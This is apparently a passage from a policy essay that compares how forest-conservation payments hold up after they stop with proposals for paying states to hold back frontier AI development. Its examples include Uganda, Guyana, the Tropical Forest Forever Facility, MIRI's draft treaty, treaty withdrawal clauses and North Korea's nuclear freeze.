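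| No programme | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 600 | 500 |
| Payments in years 1 to 4 | 1,000 | 920 | 760 | 600 | 500 |
| Extra forest | 0 | 120 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Carrilho and Wunder (2023), in *What happens after conservation payments stop?*, add a worse possibility, in which owners keep clearing at the faster rate and end up with less forest than if nobody had paid them. This could happen if they spend the payments on chainsaws, or if being paid weakens their own wish to conserve.

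When clearing returns to its old rate, the 120 hectares are safe only while there is other forest to clear. The programme has delayed the clearing by 2.4 years. If clearing never slows, the district without payments runs out of forest at the end of year 20, and the one with payments runs out during year 23. The saving becomes permanent only if something else, such as better jobs or a new law, ends the clearing before the forest runs out.

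### Uganda

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in western Uganda, reported in *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017). In 60 villages, chosen by lot from 121, a local conservation charity offered to pay forest owners for two years, from 2011 to 2013. Owners got 70,000 Ugandan shillings (about $28) per hectare at the end of each year if they had not cleared any trees. They had to enrol all their primary forest, and the charity's staff made spot checks. Owners who enrolled and then cleared forest lost the payment but faced no other penalty.

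Only 32% of eligible owners joined. Most of the others had not heard of the programme or did not understand it, and some feared it was a plot to take their land. Of those who joined, 88% kept to the contract.

The researchers measured tree cover before the trial and about 18 months into it, using satellite images sharp enough to show single large trees. Villages in the programme lost 4.2% of their tree cover, compared with 9.1% in the other villages. The researchers found no sign that owners had moved their cutting to nearby land.

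The payments worked partly because owners who were likely to clear forest enrolled. The researchers calculate that the programme would have saved no forest if the 32% who enrolled had been the owners least likely to clear.

The satellite images came too early to show what owners did once the money stopped. Jayachandran and colleagues therefore worked out the programme's value under several assumptions about later clearing:

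| After payments end, owners | Delay | Benefit per tonne | Cost per tonne | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately clear all the forest they had spared | 1 year on average | $0.37 | $0.46 | 0.8 |
| Clear 50% faster than other villages and catch up in four years | 3 years on average | $1.11 | $0.46 | 2.4 |
| Return to their normal rate | 2 years, for all later clearing too | $0.74 | $0.05 | 14.8 |

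The cost per tonne is much lower in the last row because the programme also delays every later tonne, so the same spending covers far more carbon. The benefits are based on a social cost of carbon of $39 a tonne, and the estimates have a wide margin of error. Still, whether the programme's benefits far exceeded its cost or fell slightly short depends on what owners do after the payments stop.

Several of the same researchers measured the villages again for the World Bank, using satellite images taken in December 2016, more than three years after the programme closed.

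| Share of 2011 tree cover left | 2011 | During the programme | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages with payments | 100% | 95.8% | 62.6% |
| Villages without | 100% | 90.9% | 53.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0 | 4.9 | 9.2 |

The paid villages resumed clearing after the programme ended, but their total tree loss did not catch up with that of the other villages. The World Bank puts their yearly loss after the programme at 7.4%, against 8.3% in the others. These rates look too low, because the totals in the table imply that the paid villages lost about 10% of their remaining trees each year and the others about 12%. On either calculation, the paid villages cleared slightly more slowly.

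The gap seems to have widened, which would mean some protection lasted, but the researchers cannot rule out that it held steady, with owners back at their old rate of clearing. Either result puts the programme near the bottom row of the table of benefits and costs, at about 15 to 1. *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation*, which followed 268 forest owners in and around the same programme, found that the effect on clearing was gone four years after payments ended.

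This is a good result for a two-year programme that cost 46 cents a tonne, but a poor one for anybody who wanted to keep the forest, since even the paid villages lost more than a third of their trees in five and a half years. The World Bank advises continuing payments indefinitely if the aim is to protect wildlife or water supplies, and sees short programmes as better than nothing if the aim is to delay emissions.

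### The Transamazon highway

A project in the Brazilian state of Pará gives weaker evidence for the same outcome. IPAM, a Brazilian research and conservation group, offered payments to 350 households near the Transamazon highway, mostly small farmers who raise cattle and clear patches of forest for crops. A household could earn up to 1,600 reais (about $725) a year. Of this, 30% depended on keeping at least half the property under forest, 30% on protecting trees along rivers, and 40% on farming without fire. IPAM also gave advice and free supplies to help farmers earn a living without clearing forest. The project ended in 2017 after the Amazon Fund declined to renew its funding.

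For *Permanence of avoided deforestation in a Transamazon REDD+ initiative* (2022), Carrilho, Demarchi and colleagues interviewed households in 2010, 2014 and 2019 and compared participants with households in similar communities outside the project.

| Average share of the property under forest | 2010 | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 participating households | 70% | 65% | 54% |
| 46 comparison households | 60% | 50% | 45% |

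On these simple averages, the gain had disappeared by 2019, since participants had lost 16 percentage points and the others 15. But the two groups differed from the start, so the researchers matched each participant with the most similar comparison households. The matched comparison showed that by 2014 the project had saved 7.8 to 10.3 percentage points of forest cover, or about 6 to 8 hectares on an average farm. Between 2014 and 2019, participants lost 2 to 4 points more than their matches, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Carrilho and colleagues conclude that clearing returned to its normal rate and that the forest saved earlier remained standing.

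That conclusion is shaky because there were so few households. The margin of error for 2014 to 2019 is about nine points either way, so the figures are also consistent with participants having cleared all the forest they had spared.

The interviews also cannot show whether payments kept reducing clearing until 2017, after which owners made up for the clearing they had put off, or stopped making much difference soon after they began. The 2014 interviews took place just before the first payment, and the researchers think households had already reduced clearing in 2013 in order to qualify. The period they treat as "after" therefore contains more than three years of payments and only about two years without them.

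The attempt to give farmers another source of income does not seem to have succeeded. About half of the participants said they had not adopted any of the new activities by 2019.

### Guyana

In 2009 Norway agreed to pay Guyana up to $250 million over five years for keeping deforestation low. The payments were to shrink as the yearly rate rose above 0.056%, and stop if it passed 0.1%.

*Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss* (Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt, 2019) compares Guyana with a "synthetic Guyana", built from data on other heavily forested countries such as Suriname and Gabon, to estimate what would have happened without the agreement. From 2010 to 2015, Guyana lost 35% less tree cover than the synthetic version. This kept 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air, at a cost of about $20 a tonne if the full $250 million is counted. Gold prices had soared,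 and small-scale gold mining causes more than four-fifths of the country's deforestation, so the agreement seems to have worked despite a strong incentive to clear forest.

After 2015, tree-cover loss more than doubled, and in 2016 it passed the level of the synthetic Guyana. Guyana's forestry commission disputes this increase, which would otherwise suggest that owners and miners were catching up. Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* (2019) reports that the commission used sharper satellite images and found that deforestation stayed low in 2016 and 2017. The commission pointed out that the study's data include trees killed by storms or drought as well as those people cut down, and that a severe El Niño had hit the region's forests in 2016. Roopsind stood by the study's numbers.

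The commission's argument is stronger, though not conclusive. Both datasets show low losses in 2018, which fits a year of bad weather better than a lasting return to clearing.

It is also unclear whether the payments had ended. In 2019 Norway had still not handed over part of the money, and the Government of Guyana records that Norway continued to support its forest monitoring from 2015 to 2019. Tim Laing, an economist who studied the agreement, told Mongabay that Guyana had spent little of the money at home during the payment period. If so, gold miners probably had little reason to clear less forest because of the payments, or more when the payments stopped.

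### Where protection lasted

The results were more hopeful in Ecuador's Socio Bosque programme, which suspended payments to some participants between 2015 and 2017. According to a 2020 study that Carrilho and colleagues summarise, most of these participants kept clearing less forest than similar landowners outside the programme. Those with land near roads or oil wells went back to clearing at the same rate as their neighbours.

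Ecuador's case does not fully show what happens when payments end, because the owners were still bound by their contracts and could hope to be paid again. Still, it makes sense that protection lasted only where clearing would have earned little.

The World Bank points out that if owners keep their forest without payment, perhaps they never needed paying. In Ecuador, this was probably true of only some owners, since the programme had cut yearly deforestation on enrolled land by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points while it was paying.

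Payments may have a more lasting effect when they help an owner start something profitable. Between 2003 and 2008, a project in Colombia, Nicaragua and Costa Rica paid farmers to plant trees on their pastures. In the Quindío region of Colombia, farmers had kept most of the trees four years after the payments ended, because trees and cattle together earned more than bare pasture. But a payment for leaving old forest alone creates no other source of income, so the owner still has a reason to clear the forest when the payments stop.

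Carrilho and Wunder also cite a study from Sumatra in which villages ended up losing more forest than they would have without the payments. There are too few studies to say how common each outcome is.

### The Tropical Forest Forever Facility

If forests need payments indefinitely, the payments need a source of money that doesn't run out. The Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF), which Brazil launched at the UN climate summit in November 2025, is an investment fund meant to provide one. It aims to raise $125 billion, a fifth from governments and the rest from institutional investors, and to pay forest countries out of the returns, according to Project Drawdown's *What to know about the Tropical Forest Forever Facility from COP30*.

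The TFFF would pay countries about $4 a year for each hectare of standing tropical forest, whether or not the forest is under threat. It would keep paying countries after they succeed in reducing deforestation, whereas schemes that pay for avoided emissions then pay less (Ecosystem Marketplace, 2025).

On its own, $4 a hectare would deter nobody, since a country that cleared a hectare would lose only $4 a year. The TFFF therefore takes a much larger sum out of the year's payment for each hectare lost. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *COP30* gives the amounts:

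| Loss | Deduction per hectare |
|---|---|
| Clearing, when the national rate is below 0.3% a year | $400, or the payment for 100 hectares if countries get less than $4 a hectare |
| Clearing, when the rate is 0.3% to 0.5% | The payment for 200 hectares, or $800 at the full rate |
| Damage by fire | The payment for 35 hectares, or $140 at the full rate |

A country with 10 million hectares of forest would earn $40 million a year if it lost none. Clearing one hectare would cost it $400 that year, plus the $4 that the hectare would have earned in every later year, which is worth about $80 today at a 5% discount rate. The total cost is $480, or just under $1 per tonne of carbon dioxide if the hectare held 500 tonnes.

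The next table applies the deductions to different amounts of clearing, leaving out the $4 on the cleared hectares. It assumes, as the Centre describes, that the higher deduction applies to every hectare once the national rate reaches 0.3%.

| Share cleared in the year | Hectares cleared | Deduction | Payment left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | $4 million | $36 million |
| 0.2% | 20,000 | $8 million | $32 million |
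| 0.29% | 29,000 | $11.6 million | $28.4 million |
| 0.3% | 30,000 | $24 million | $16 million |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | $40 million | $0 |

On this reading, clearing the thousand hectares that take the country from 0.29% to 0.3% costs it $12.4 million. A government close to that line would have a strong reason to prevent the clearing that would cross it, and also to dispute the satellite data. At 0.5% the country loses that year's whole payment, and a deduction can't take back money from earlier years, so further clearing that year brings no further loss of payments.

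An assessment by Rainforest Foundation Norway (2025) found that the deductions could give countries a clear price for each extra hectare they lose. But the government would pay that price, rather than the farmers who clear the land. The government must pass on 20% of what it receives to Indigenous peoples and local communities but can decide how. As in Mozambique, it would still have to find a way to restrain everyone else who might clear forest.

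The deduction for fire is much smaller than the one for clearing. The fires that burned about 11,800 hectares of Rimba Raya in 2026 would cost Indonesia about $1.7 million under this rule, if it all counted as damaged. The first concept note, TFFF (2024), deducted 100 hectares for each hectare damaged or cleared. A later version lowered the penalty for damage to $100 a hectare, and the August 2025 version raised it to $140, according to Plant-for-the-Planet, a tree-planting charity.

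Only fire counts as damage, so a country can let loggers thin its forests without losing money, as long as enough trees remain for the land to qualify. Devex's *Brazil's forest finance plan takes shape ahead of COP30* reports that donors and campaigners agree this is inadequate but could not settle on a better measure. A technical committee is meant to keep reviewing the rule and recommend stricter ones.

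The deterrent also depends on how the fund's investments perform. Project Drawdown notes that countries may receive less in years of poor returns. If the payment fell to $2 a hectare, the deduction for each hectare cleared would fall from $400 to $200. If financial markets slumped while crop prices were high, the deterrent would weaken just when farmers had the most to gain from clearing.

A year after its launch, the TFFF had an interim charter, a board and the World Bank as its host, but too little money, according to Eco-Business's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility turns one, and is billions short*. The Global Forest Coalition's *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026), which opposes the fund for relying on private investors and debt from poorer countries, says President Lula's election victory in Brazil saved the fund for now.

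The deductions therefore still exist only on paper. Norway says it can sign an agreement and release its money only if sponsor governments commit $10 billion by the end of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Canada Commits Up to C$560 Million to Tropical Forest Facility*, 2026). In November, Canada offered up to C$560 million over four years, but the pledges at that month's UN climate summit fell short (Carbon Brief, *Forest funding pledges fall short*, 2026).

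## How a state paid to hold back on AI could resume development

No government or fund yet pays a state to hold back on AI development. The idea is only a proposal, and the two leading AI powers have so far agreed to much less.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify its use. The talks would also cover sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

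The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which may be the same understanding. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that Trump also promised in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Nothing made public from these meetings limits how capable either country's AI can become.

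The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has produced the most detailed draft of such a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would attract other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and would pressure reluctant ones with sanctions. A cash payment would be another such incentive.

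### What would count as a reversal

A reversal in a forest programme releases carbon that somebody has already paid to keep stored. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be a state developing a capability it had already been paid not to develop.

The state could cause an intentional reversal by resuming development, openly or in secret. An unintentional reversal could happen if thieves copied a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on), if a researcher leaked a new training method, or if a developer in another country published a model stronger than the agreement allows. The state would be partly at fault for a theft if security was poor, but it could do nothing about a foreign release.

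A state paid under a treaty to hold back on AI could resume development by leaving the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this, under strict conditions, when circumstances change fundamentally in a way the parties did not foresee. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds such changes hard to predict but thinks one likely case is that a country outside the treaty gets a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the treaty's members have.

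How much delay the payer keeps after a reversal depends on how fast the state can work once it resumes. Suppose a state is six years of work away from a dangerous system and accepts payment to stop for four years. If it then resumes at its old speed, it finishes in year 10, and the payer has bought a four-year delay. If it resumes at three times its old speed, it needs only two more years and finishes in year 6, the same year as without the payment. These two cases match two of the outcomes for forests after payments stop, in which owners either return to their old rate of clearing or clear faster until they catch up.

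### What the state keeps

How quickly a state can advance after resuming AI development depends on its latent capability, meaning the chips, models, knowledge and staff it still has. Some of these are much easier to remove than others.

| What the state has | Can it give this up? | Can others check? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, by exporting or destroying them | Mostly, if inspectors can find the existing stock |
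| Data centres | Yes, but an empty one is quick to refill | Yes, from power use, heat and satellite images |
| Chip factories | Yes | Yes, because there are few of them and they are large |
| Model weights | Yes, by deleting every copy | No, because a hidden copy is easy to keep |
| Algorithms | No | Only indirectly |
| Staff | No, but they can take other work | Partly, through interviews and employment records |

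Chips are the best target for monitoring because training an advanced model takes thousands of them, and they are expensive and specialised. Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. A state could still hide some, or rent computing power in another country. In November 2026 the US government tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent advanced chips, according to AsiaOne.

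Model weights are much harder to control. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Inspectors could watch a state delete its copies but could not show that no others existed.

Relatively few people know how to build the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. That is few enough people to interview and keep employed in other work. In the 1990s, governments funded a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics, so a determined state could train replacements.

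The number of chips a state keeps largely determines how quickly it could break the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations. The table assumes that each chip does 10^15 useful calculations a second, about half an H100's peak speed at low precision.

| Chips | Time to reach the limit | Time to reach 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
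| 16 | 2 years | 198 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A real project would take longer because staff would also have to prepare data, run experiments and fix failures. But a state with a large data centre could still pass the limit before an inspector's report reached anyone able to act on it.

An agreement could make a state's chips less useful for training without removing them. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would let the state use AI but not train it. However, a state that expelled the inspectors could replace the cables.

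### How latent capability grows under full compliance

A limit on computing power doesn't stop researchers from finding better ways to use it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a state could obey the limit and still build steadily stronger models:

| Years since the agreement began | What a run at the limit is worth, using the first year's methods | Chips that can do what 16 did at the start |
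|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 calculations | 16 |
| 1 | 3 times as many | 5 |
| 2 | 9 times | 2 |
| 3 | 27 times | Less than 1 |
| 5 | 243 times | Less than a tenth of 1 |

Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and, eventually, home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at once.

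The draft agreement therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much stronger or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but are less confident that they would notice a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

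Existing models add to the problem because they can help design their successors. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the models of the time were not obviously good enough at this to matter much, but warned that monitoring would get harder the longer governments waited. By late 2026, AI models were significantly speeding up AI research. A state that runs only permitted models on monitored chips could now use those models to look for better training methods. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check what the models were being asked to do, which is more intrusive than checking whether the chips are training a new model.

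If AI models speed up AI research, a small rise in the permitted level of development can greatly shorten the time a state would need to reach a dangerous one. Suppose it takes 12 months to get from 60% to 80% of the way to a dangerous system. The remaining 20% would take another 12 months, but models at the 80% level double the speed of research and cut that to six. A state that must stop at 60% is then 18 months away from a dangerous system, while one that may go to 80% is six months away.

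A state that expects the agreement to end on a known date can prepare in other ways. Finke points out that developers confident the limits will lapse can spend the last years getting ready to expand. They could build power stations and train engineers without breaking a limit on training runs.

### Twelve months' notice and a certified loss of capability

MIRI's draft agreement would remove most of a state's latent capability before it leaves. *Article XV*, the withdrawal clause in a version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets a state leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or use dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making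 equipment. After it leaves, other countries can still take "protective actions", the draft's term for measures to stop a dangerous AI project.

Requiring states to shut down all existing chips and the factories that make them would be much stricter than the forest programmes that let a government leave by giving up a small share of its credits. To resume development, a state that complied would have to rebuild its supply of chips from almost nothing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments did this worldwide, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. A single state that left might need less time, because it could try to buy or smuggle chips from countries that still had them.

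The clause's main weakness is that it penalises a state for giving notice. A state that announces its departure loses its chips, while one that resumes development without notice keeps them and may face the same protective actions. The clause would work best on states that want to leave for reasons such as the cost of inspections and have no plan to build dangerous AI.

The certificate would also cover only part of the state's capacity to develop AI. Inspectors can count disabled chips, but they can't certify that the state has lost the knowledge to train a model or that nobody kept a copy of the weights.

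Enforcement against the United States and China, the two most powerful members, would be harder still. Under the draft, they are the first members of the Executive Council, which has to agree by consensus before inspectors can visit a suspected site, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each country's intelligence agencies to watch the other country, which would help to detect a violation but not to remove the chips.

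The draft leaves chips in place while a state remains a member. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this makes breakout time too short. They considered having governments destroy all AI chips, which would lengthen it. They decided that this was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI, because they think inspectors could track the chips. Their proposal therefore relies on inspectors and on other countries' willingness to act quickly.

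### Four months' notice

Finke proposes a shorter and simpler exit. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when members could safely relax the limits. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, without giving up any chips.

The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre to house them. The members would need to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months, but the fastest completed construction of a leading AI site took only about four. With a longer notice period, the outsider could catch up while the members were still bound.

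Finke's survey of earlier treaties shows how much notice periods vary:

| Treaty | Notice | What members did |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody left, though Russia's president admitted a violation |
| New START, on US and Russian nuclear weapons | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement | 12 months | The United States gave notice twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Nobody left |
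| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan gave notice |

Four months is shorter than most. It falls at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites.

The period also depends heavily on where governments set the limit. Finke assumes a limit close to what one US data centre contributes to training a leading model. Under MIRI's much lower limit, an outsider with 1,000 chips could match the members in 12 days, and many existing buildings could house that many chips. Finke accepts that construction times could fall and that good monitoring of outsiders could warn members earlier.

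A short notice period protects members from an outsider but does little to protect them from each other. A member with 100,000 chips could wait out the four-month notice period and then train a model at 100 times MIRI's limit in less than two weeks. The other members could use the four months to talk it out of leaving, but they could also prepare to leave themselves, and one departure could then end the agreement.

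Finke includes the clause partly because governments may refuse to join an agreement they can't leave. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

### A limit set by breakout time

Notice periods work only if the departing state announces its plans. Breakout time is how long a state would need, with or without warning, to go from what an agreement permits to the capability it forbids. A proposal circulated in September 2026 would use breakout time to set the agreement's limits. Governments would choose which models and how many chips to permit so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to build a dangerous system. The proposal counts a system as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable a biological weapons attack.

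The idea of breakout time comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, where it meant the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, this was two to three months. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, cut its stockpile to 300 kilograms and put most of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into monitored storage. These steps raised the breakout time to about a year, and in return other governments lifted sanctions.

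The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in steps. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, and in 2022 American officials estimated that it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in a few weeks. Iran had kept its centrifuges and engineers and had learned to build better machines. The limits worked while both sides observed them, and inspectors could measure the result by counting centrifuges and weighing uranium.

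AI has no material like uranium that can be measured to calculate breakout time, so any estimate would be rough. The proposal targets two to three years to give confidence that the true figure is at least one. It would also let the supervising authority tighten the limits later. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, for example, the authority could order developers to destroy their strongest models and go back to weaker ones, or cut the number of chips each developer could hold.

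The proposal described some of the models available in September 2026 as already too capable, and suggested destroying the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's strongest models. Destroying them would affect the companies that had spent heavily on them and the people who used them every day. Nobody can verify that no copy survives when weights are deleted.

Destroying the leading models would also gain less time than it seems. The proposal puts fully self-improving AI one to two years away at the current pace, and models whose weights are freely available six to eight months behind the leaders. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so those models would become the new starting point:

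| | Months to a dangerous system |
|---|---|
| From the leading models | 12 to 24 |
| From the best freely available models | 18 to 32 |
| The proposal's target | 24 to 36 |

Governments would therefore have to cut the number of chips as well, and more deeply with each stronger model that somebody releases.

States would also be reluctant to accept a limit that an authority can tighten at any time. A state would be agreeing to give up assets in future because of a leak it might not have caused, based on an estimate it could not check. But a fixed limit would gradually stop working as algorithms improved. Of the three proposals, this one deals most directly with the danger that a state resumes without warning. The other two depend more on the state following the exit rules.

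### North Korea's frozen reactors

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, the United States promised North Korea energy in return for a freeze on its nuclear programme. The deal let North Korea keep most of what it would need to resume the programme.

North Korea shut down its small working reactor at Yongbyon and the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. International inspectors sealed the sites and watched them with cameras. About 8,000 used fuel rods, with enough plutonium for around half a dozen bombs, stayed in the country in sealed containers.

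In return, an international consortium was to build two modern reactors, less suited to making weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The United States spent more than $400 million on the deal, mainly for oil. The consortium spent about $1.5 billion on the reactors, most of it from South Korea and Japan, but never finished them.

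In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another way to make a bomb. The freeze then collapsed quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2002 | The consortium decides to stop the oil shipments |
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces that it will restart its reactor |
| Late December 2002 | It removes the seals, disables the cameras and expels the inspectors |
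| 10 January 2003 | It announces its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Late February 2003 | The reactor is running again |
| End of June 2003 | It has extracted the plutonium from all 8,000 rods, by its own later account |
| October 2006 | It tests its first nuclear bomb |

The freeze had lasted eight years, but North Korea restarted the reactor within 11 weeks of announcing that it would.

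The Non-Proliferation Treaty's three-month notice period for withdrawal did not slow North Korea down. North Korea had given notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal took effect, so in 2003 it claimed that only one day of notice remained. Finke notes that many members still don't recognise the withdrawal, but this did not stop the reactor.

The rods mattered more than the reactor, which could produce enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. Without the rods, North Korea would have needed roughly six years to make the plutonium it extracted in about six months. The framework required the rods to leave the country only as the consortium delivered the new reactors, and it let North Korea put off dismantling its old reactors until the new ones were complete. North Korea had little reason to give up its bargaining power earlier, because it didn't trust the United States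 to finish paying. A state that agreed to stop developing AI would have the same reason to keep its chips and weights until the last payment.

The deal still achieved something, because North Korea's two larger reactors, which could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs, had deteriorated badly by the time the freeze ended and were never completed. Unused chips would also lose much of their value in eight years, as long as the state couldn't replace them with newer ones. Stored model weights, however, don't deteriorate, and if research continued elsewhere, the state could use them with better methods than it had when it stopped.

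## Which forest safeguards would work for AI agreements

Anyone paying a state to hold back on AI would want better protection than the North Korean deal gave. Forest programmes use buffer pools, clawbacks, discounts for temporary results and yearly payments. Studies of these programmes don't cover AI, so the arguments and calculations that follow are inferences unless an author is named, and the dollar figures are invented.

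### What could a buffer pool hold?

A buffer pool works when losses are small compared with the pool, mostly independent, and easy to replace with something of the same kind. The loss from a state resuming AI development would probably meet none of these conditions.

A buffer pool for an AI agreement would include too few states to spread the risk. In early 2025 the most advanced AI companies were mainly in the United States and China, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). If each country put 20% of its restraint into a pool, the pool could replace less than half of what would be lost if one of them ended its restraint. The other would probably do the same, leaving nobody to cover either loss.

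It is also unclear what the pool would contain. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article by Christoph, proposes capping the computing power that developers can use for high-risk training runs and letting them trade permits. Such a system could have a buffer pool. Suppose ten states together hold permits for 100 units of computing power and put permits for ten units into a pool. If one state exceeds its allowance by eight units, cancelling permits for eight units from the pool keeps total use within the cap. But the state still has a model trained with eight extra units, and smaller training runs elsewhere don't remove it.

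A pool of money could pay for defences or compensate victims, but it couldn't restore the lost delay. The closest thing to a reserve of the same kind is another state's ability to restart its own AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower, in which a side that catches the other advancing in secret restarts development if it still has time to respond. The threat may deter cheating, but carrying it out would leave two states developing dangerous AI instead of one.

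Even small accidental losses are hard to cover. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government says it has lost some chips and nobody can tell whether it is lying. Suppose 500 chips go missing and the government switches off 500 others to correct the total. Whoever has the missing chips could still use them to reach the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement in about 23 days. A better remedy, which Aarne and Petrie suggest, is to build chips that need a digitally signed licence to run, so that the authorities can refuse licences to the missing ones.

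### Bonds and chips held abroad

A clawback deters only a party that can be made to pay. No court could force a major power to return $100 billion, and a state that had just developed much stronger AI could refuse even more easily. The payer therefore needs something of value to be outside the state's control before the agreement starts.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss this idea for a different promise. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is escrow, in which a third party holds American money or other assets and the United States forfeits them if it breaks its word. A state could back a promise not to develop AI in the same way. Patell and Guest see three main difficulties:

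- **When to return the assets.** If the escrow has an end date, a state can wait until it gets everything back and then break its promise.
- **How much to hold.** A sum large enough to deter may be politically impossible. A sum that looks large today could also become trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer.
- **How to protect the assets.** A state with powerful AI might take them back by force.

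They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using assets that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. To discourage theft, the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed a violation.

An independent body should hold the bond and decide when the state forfeits it, because a payer that could keep the bond after a violation would have a reason to allege one. A poorer state might be unable to post a bond at the start. If the payer instead withheld $5 billion of a $10 billion yearly payment and put it in an account earning 5%, the balance would take about 14 years to reach $100 billion. The deterrent would be weak in the early years, and the state would have only half of each payment to spend.

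A state can post chips as a bond and keep using them. Patell and Guest suggest housing a large number of chips in a country the owner has little control over and letting the owner run them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a violation. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make a similar proposal in *Verification for International AI Governance* for neutral data centres that both sides inspect. A state with chips in such a centre would lose some of its computing power if it left the agreement.

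The delay this causes depends on how many chips a state keeps at home. For a state with 100,000 chips, the table shows how long the chips left at home would take to complete a training run 100 times the draft agreement's limit, at the chip speed assumed earlier.

| Share of chips abroad | Chips at home | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 12 days |
| 50% | 50,000 | 23 days |
| 90% | 10,000 | 4 months |
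| 99% | 1,000 | 3 years |

Moving half the chips abroad would be expensive and controversial, yet it would add less than two weeks of warning. To get years of warning, the state would have to move nearly all of its chips, and inspectors would have to be confident that it had no others.

The host must also be able to act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of data centres outside the United States, points out that legal jurisdiction over a data centre doesn't necessarily give a government control of it. The company that runs the centre may also answer to its own government. If a Chinese company ran China's chips in a neutral country, or an American company ran America's, the home government might be able to copy the models or disrupt a seizure. A small host could also give in to threats from the state whose chips it held, or keep the chips and start developing AI itself.

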